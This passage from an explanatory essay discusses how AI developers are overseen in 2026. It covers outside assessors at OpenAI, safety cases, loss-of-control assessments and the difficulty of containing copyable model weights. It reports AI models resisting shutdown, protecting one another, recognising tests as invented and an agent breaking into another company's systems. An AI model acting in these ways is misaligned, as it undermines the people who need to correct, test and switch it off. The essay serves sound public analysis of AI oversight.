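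Many researchers said this fell short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff it speaks to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over another matter, but the limits it lists come from the announcements. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

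Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors and of OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but agrees that the company has not kept Altman's promise. Assessors who see only what a company chooses to show them can still find faults, as METR and Redwood did, but they can't report that what they haven't seen is secure.

Even full access might not be enough. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. If people can inspect machines only with the help of other machines, they need a way to check that those other machines are reliable. This need is more pressing because Potter and colleagues found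 that models sometimes protect one another.

OpenAI has also called for safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. OpenAI says its outside assessments complement its own safety cases. Safety cases resemble the cautious rule that the computability proof permits, because the developer must show that a system is safe before running it. But the evidence for an AI model would be mostly tests and reasoning, not mathematical proof, and somebody other than the developer would have to be able to reject the case.

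No outsider had that power over these companies' training runs as of late November 2026. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing still took place inside the companies, and OpenAI's four assessors had only just started. Bonta's lawsuit might change this for OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

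### How near is a loss of control?

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a shared scientific assessment, with more than 100 expert contributors and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible" (as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). By that definition, an agent that breaks into another company's computers and is back under control within days is a serious warning, but probably not a loss of control.

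Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagree about how likely such a loss is. They saw early signs of the abilities it would require, but also large gaps in the evidence. They also reported that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This weakens one of the guards' main advantages, which is that they can test a copy in thousands of invented situations. Those tests reveal little if the copy recognises the situations as invented.

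The report came out in February, before the summer's incidents. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cited it and still held that current abilities were insufficient for a loss of control, though it noted growing evidence for each of the abilities involved. In October, a review titled *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found only weak evidence that present and near-term models could cause such a loss. It attributed this to immature testing methods and warned against taking it to mean that the risk is low. The warning is reasonable, but poor tests can also overstate a danger, as some of the shutdown experiments did when their instructions were confusing.

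The Singapore document distinguishes between systems that actively undermine human control and people who passively give it up. Guarding can remedy only the first problem. It would not stop the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and his co-authors describe, because people themselves would be handing over the decisions.

### Machines that nobody is guarding

Guarding one machine perfectly doesn't protect anyone from a similar machine built elsewhere. If one company can build a superintelligence, others will probably be able to before long, and some of them may think containment is a waste of money.

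Competition makes careful guarding harder to sustain. A company that spends 20 percent more on computing, delays a release and keeps its model off the internet has a slower, more expensive product than a rival that does none of this. PYMNTS's headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* shows how the business press saw OpenAI's August slowdown. OpenAI's decision shows that a company can resist commercial pressure, but it followed a public scandal, and without one the pause would have been harder to justify to investors. A rule that bound every developer in a country would remove much of the disadvantage among them, but not against foreign rivals.

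Models are also hard to contain because they are easy to copy. A company may keep a successful model in many data centres, some of which belong to other firms, and a thief needs to copy it only once. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights for anyone to download. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on an inexpensive one-terabyte drive. If a model turned out to be dangerous after others had copied it, its developer could delete its own copies but couldn't recall the rest.

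Publishing weights is useful because independent researchers can study the model without asking permission, and a handful of companies don't get to decide who may use it. Published models have also usually been less capable than the best private ones, so guarding the leading machines might give people time to learn what the next generation of public models could do. A stored copy of the weights does nothing until someone runs it. Running a very large model takes several expensive chips, and running a million copies takes data centres, whose owners can refuse or call the police. Governments could therefore still limit how many copies run, even after losing track of how many exist. That limit would help much less against a model that could do serious damage using only the computers in a single office.

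### Keeping the ability to switch it off

Bengio, who chairs the international report, takes a firmer position than the report does. In NDTV's *AI Self-Preservation?*, he warns that some systems show early signs of self-preservation and says people need to remain able to shut them down. He opposes giving advanced AI legal rights because he fears they would prevent such shutdowns.

The experiments he has in mind are stronger evidence that machines resist shutdown because of unfinished tasks and conflicting instructions than because they wish to survive, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the motive. A machine that blocks its off switch to finish a maths problem is as hard to stop as one that does so out of fear. His objection to giving machines rights is weaker. Some lawyers have proposed rights that would still permit a temporary shutdown, and Salib and Goldstein think that a machine with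 something to lose would be less likely to fight. Still, the benefits of their proposal depend on how machines respond to incentives, while a working off switch is useful even if nobody understands the machine.

Researchers have studied how to design machines that accept shutdown, as in the off-switch game, but people also have to be willing to press the switch and leave it off. OpenAI didn't manage this with GPT-4o. Its pauses in 2026 mostly affected training and internal work, so the public could keep using its products. Switching off a model that hospitals, banks and power companies relied on would do harm within hours, and the people in charge might hesitate long enough to give a dangerous machine the time it needed.

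Hospitals prepare for power cuts by testing their backup generators on a schedule. Essential services could similarly prepare for the loss of AI by working without it for a day every few months and keeping enough staff who know how to do so.
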